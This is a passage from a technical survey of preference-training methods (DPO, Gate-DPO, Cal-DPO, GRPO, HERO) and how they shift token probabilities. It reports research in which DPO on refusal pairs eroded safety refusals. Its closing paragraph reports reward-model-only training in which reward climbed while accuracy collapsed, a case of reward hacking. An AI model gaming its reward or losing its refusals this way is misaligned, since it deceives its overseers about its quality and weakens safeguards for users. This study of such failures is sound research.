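The biggest fall, in the first row, was harmless because the probability went to tokens with the same meaning. The harmful cases came from pairs with similar meanings. Training moves the model's internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, and the subtraction cancels whatever the two have in common. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so the remaining direction may have little to do with negation, and "Yes" can lie further along it than "No".

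The same effect partly undid safety training. Razin and colleagues had each model answer a set of unsafe prompts twice, and a judge model preferred refusals to non-refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts. When both answers were refusals, the preference still made one of them a negative example. A pass-or-fail check for refusal would have given both full marks and produced no update.

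Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding a loss term for imitating the chosen answer also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less. Razin and colleagues note that DPO generally works well for following instructions, so displacement is probably often harmless there.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe another route, the *squeezing effect*, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and an update penalizes the last. As in the earlier three-token example, the other logits rise in proportion to their probabilities. The most likely token's logit rises so much more than the others that only this token becomes more probable. Per unit step, the four probabilities change by +0.091, −0.044, −0.032 and −0.014. Most of the probability gained by the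 most likely token comes from the two middle tokens, which the update did not penalize.

This side effect would cancel out if the update also rewarded another token at the same position, as DPO does where the two answers first differ. After that point, each penalty on the rejected answer no longer has a matching reward at the same position.

Ren and Sutherland tracked the probability of many kinds of answer while training small models on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and rewordings of both all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen answer and added up the log-probabilities of those tokens. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, which means the model was putting much more probability on its top tokens. These were often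 not the tokens in the chosen answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

### Limiting the penalty

Mouiche and Bahi measured the same pattern in May 2026 with Pythia-410M, a small open model. DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by 11.90 on average and that of rejected answers by 26.35, which makes a typical chosen answer about 150,000 times less likely. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected answer's term in Δ by

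g = σ(50 · (s − 0.10))

where s is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities. At s = 0.2 the penalty is nearly intact (g = 0.99), and at s = 0.05 it has almost gone (g = 0.08). The table compares it with earlier remedies. All figures are changes in log-probability, and the first column is the gain of chosen over rejected answers.

| Method | Chosen minus rejected | Chosen | Unrelated answers |
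|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Imitate both answers first, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The second row is Ren and Sutherland's remedy, which makes rejected answers more likely before DPO penalizes them. In their experiments, after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers 69% of the time and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. In this test, the remedy reduced the damage to unrelated answers but not the fall in the probability of chosen ones. *DPO-Shift* (2025), which weakens the rejected term by the same factor for every pair, helped little in the same test.

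Gate-DPO's lead over Cal-DPO is small. Cal-DPO pulls each answer's score towards a fixed target, which in effect gives the scores a zero point. Both results suggest that the chosen answer's probability holds up once something limits how far the rejected answer's probability can fall. However, they don't measure how good the answers are.

Cho and colleagues build the limit into the loss by replacing the rejected answer's probability with a mixture of its current and original values. With equal shares, the policy that makes both answers less likely has a loss of 0.694, slightly higher than before training, and the one that doubles the chosen answer's probability has a loss of 0.645. As long as training keeps lowering this loss, the chosen answer can't drop below half its original probability. The more common remedy, adding a term that rewards imitating the chosen answer, is harder to tune.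 With the usual settings (β = 0.1 and a weight of 1 on the extra term), imitation pushes the chosen answer's probability up at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, so the preference has little effect on that answer.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to penalties that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most sharply, and proposes an optimizer that avoids those directions. Removing the penalty on rejected answers altogether could also do harm. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that, late in training, this part of DPO began to help on material unlike the training data, which may be part of why DPO generalizes better than imitation alone.

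### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

DPO usually trains on answers that the current policy did not generate. *DPO-Shift* notes that in UltraFeedback, several language models wrote the answers and GPT-4 picked the better ones. Both answers in a pair may therefore be unlikely under the policy from the start, and squeezing is strongest when training penalizes an unlikely answer.

Training on fixed pairs also keeps penalizing mistakes that the policy no longer makes. In Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run, rejected answers became about 280 billion times less likely. With β at 0.1, a pair with the average gain of 14.45 in the log-probability margin between its two answers would still have 38% of its original weight. A policy trained on its own samples would almost never produce that rejected answer again, so the penalty would stop.

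Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones have the same average effect only when the answers are sampled from the current policy. With fixed pairs, the average direction of the update also depends on how much of it comes from penalties.

Sampling answer pairs from the model once, before training, is not enough. Razin and colleagues did this in the refusal experiment, and the refusal rate still fell by more than half. By the end of training, the model had changed since the pairs were sampled, and the two answers in most pairs had been too similar from the start.

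### A related effect in GRPO

GRPO with a verifier samples new answers at every step, but penalizing wrong answers can still keep the right ones from becoming much more likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, sampled eight answers to each mathematics question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they made one GRPO update from the same starting weights and measured how the log-probability of the right answers changed.

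The right answers barely gained probability on many questions, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model they lost probability on a significant share of questions. When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties on wrong answers, the right answers gained several times as much on many of these questions. With another model, however, the right answers to some questions gained less without the penalties.

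The worst-affected questions had wrong answers that were nearly right, or right answers that the verifier rejected for their format. For example, one task is to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong answer lists the primes correctly, then drops 29 and counts eight instead of nine. GRPO also penalizes the correct steps that this answer shares with the right answers.

Deng and colleagues' remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), scores each token of a wrong answer by how much penalizing it would lower the probability of the right answers in the same group. The score sums the similarities between the model's internal vector at that token and its vectors at each token of the right answers, weighted by how similar the prediction errors at the two tokens are. If the score exceeds a threshold based on how strongly the right answers support one another, the method shrinks or removes the penalty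 on that token. In the one-update test, this raised the right answers' probability on every question, and by more than sparing the same number of random tokens did. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis to GRPO and defines a similar score for finding harmful tokens before an update.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after full training runs.

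| Model and training data | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaleR | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The gains are all in the same direction, but they are fragile. The largest, 2.4 points on the 3-billion-parameter model, comes entirely from AMC, where five more correct answers out of 40 raised the five-test average by 2.5 points. The evidence from the probability measurements that the effect exists is stronger than the evidence from these scores that fixing it matters.

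Raising the probability of the sampled right answers also does not necessarily improve the policy. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without any penalties gave an average accuracy of 39.8%, 1.3 percentage points below ordinary GRPO. A right answer from one group can lose probability while the policy's overall chance of being right goes up.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Preferences can also supply the reward during GRPO. A judge compares every pair of answers in a group, and each answer's reward is its *win rate*, the share of its comparisons it wins. In a group of four with a consistent ranking, the win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The two better answers get positive advantages and the two worse ones get negative advantages, even if all four are terrible. The spacing is the same as in GOPO, the rank-based method described earlier. The average win rate is always 0.5, so the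 reward curve stays flat whether the policy improves or gets worse.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* shows that subtracting the group's mean gives win rates more weight than intended. An answer ordinarily has no influence on the rewards of the others, but with win rates, each win also lowers a rival's reward. This lowers the baseline, so the winner benefits from both its own higher reward and the lower baseline. In a group of K answers, the win rate counts K/(K − 1) times as much as intended, which is double in a group of two and 1.14 times in a group of eight. If the win rate is the only reward, this just makes the updates larger. If the designer adds it to a reward for correctness, the extra weight shifts the balance toward the win rate.

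Preferences can also form a cycle, in which answer A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits such a cycle. With such preferences, GRPO's update isn't the gradient of any single objective, and the policy may circle among the three answers without settling.

The paper's experiments test other group-dependent rewards, mainly ones meant to encourage variety. The side effect is reversed for these rewards, because an answer that differs from the others raises their rewards as well as its own, and so raises its own baseline. A bonus for differing keeps three sevenths of its proper weight in groups of eight, a third in groups of four and none in groups of two. In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model answered survey questions as a random adult from a given country and was rewarded for matching the real spread of opinion. Training with groups of two raised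 the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, because the model gave the majority's answer almost every time.

The paper's correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward and cut the error to 0.08. It would not help with pure win rates, because their total is fixed and the average update would be zero. A simpler option is to compare each answer with a fixed set of answers from a frozen model. The reward then does not depend on the group, and a win rate of 0.5 means that the answer is about as good as the frozen model's.

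### Combining a verifier with a reward model

A verifier provides the zero that preference scores lack, and a reward model can rank answers that the verifier marks the same. Tao and colleagues combine them in a method called HERO. Among the answers with the same verdict, let u be an answer's position between the lowest reward-model score (0) and the highest (1). The reward is

−α + 2αu if the verifier rejects the answer

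1 − α + 2αu if the verifier accepts it

When α is 0.05, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers score between 0.95 and 1.05. An accepted answer therefore always scores higher than a rejected one, even if the reward model rates the rejected one much higher.

The method therefore ranks accepted answers above rejected ones, but it doesn't always give accepted answers positive advantages and rejected ones negative advantages. An α of 0.05 is small enough to guarantee this in groups of eight that contain both verdicts. With an α of 0.1, which Tao and colleagues used for problems that are harder to check, the sign can flip when nearly all the answers in a group have the same verdict. For example, if seven of eight answers are accepted and six of those score near the top of their range, the mean is 0.925, and the seventh accepted answer, at 0.9, gets a negative advantage.

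When the verifier rejects all eight answers, dividing by the standard deviation removes the limit, as it does with the small bonuses for failed software repairs. If the answers' scores are evenly spaced from −0.05 to 0.05, the highest-scoring answer gets +1.53, more than the +1 that a right answer gets when half the group is right. If all eight answers are right and their scores are spaced the same way, the lowest-scoring answer gets −1.53.

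The table shows the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after training on problems that are easy for a rule to check, problems that are hard for a rule to check, or a mixture of both. Each cell gives the average on four tests with easily checked answers, followed by the average on two tests that needed GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
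|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixture | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO did best on both sets of tests with all three kinds of training problems. However, one entry may be a copying error, since the reward-model results on all four easily checked tests are identical in the last two rows. With a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, HERO's average scores also led by about 2 to 6 points. Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a pass-or-fail checker raised the hard-to-check average from 57.1 to 62.5, compared with 66.3 for HERO, so more than half of HERO's gain is available without graded scores.

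The limits on the reward model's influence were important. A plain weighted sum of the two rewards scored at most 58.7 on the easily checked tests and 61.4 on HardVerify-Math, one of the two harder tests, while HERO scored 62.0 and 73.2. Grading only the rejected answers raised the HardVerify-Math score from 62.2 to 68.4, while grading only the accepted ones raised it to 65.2. Ranking the rejected answers seems to have helped here, although the method sometimes reinforces them.

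HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely, and Tao and colleagues credit this with 3.8 points on HardVerify-Math. In their formula, the weight multiplies every reward in a group, so dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel it. Either their software applies the weight after this division, or the gain has another cause.

With the reward model alone, training on problems that are hard to check collapsed. The average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500, however, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero by step 150. The scores in the table presumably come from before the collapse. On problems that a rule could check, training with the same reward model did not collapse, and accuracy levelled off at about 80%.
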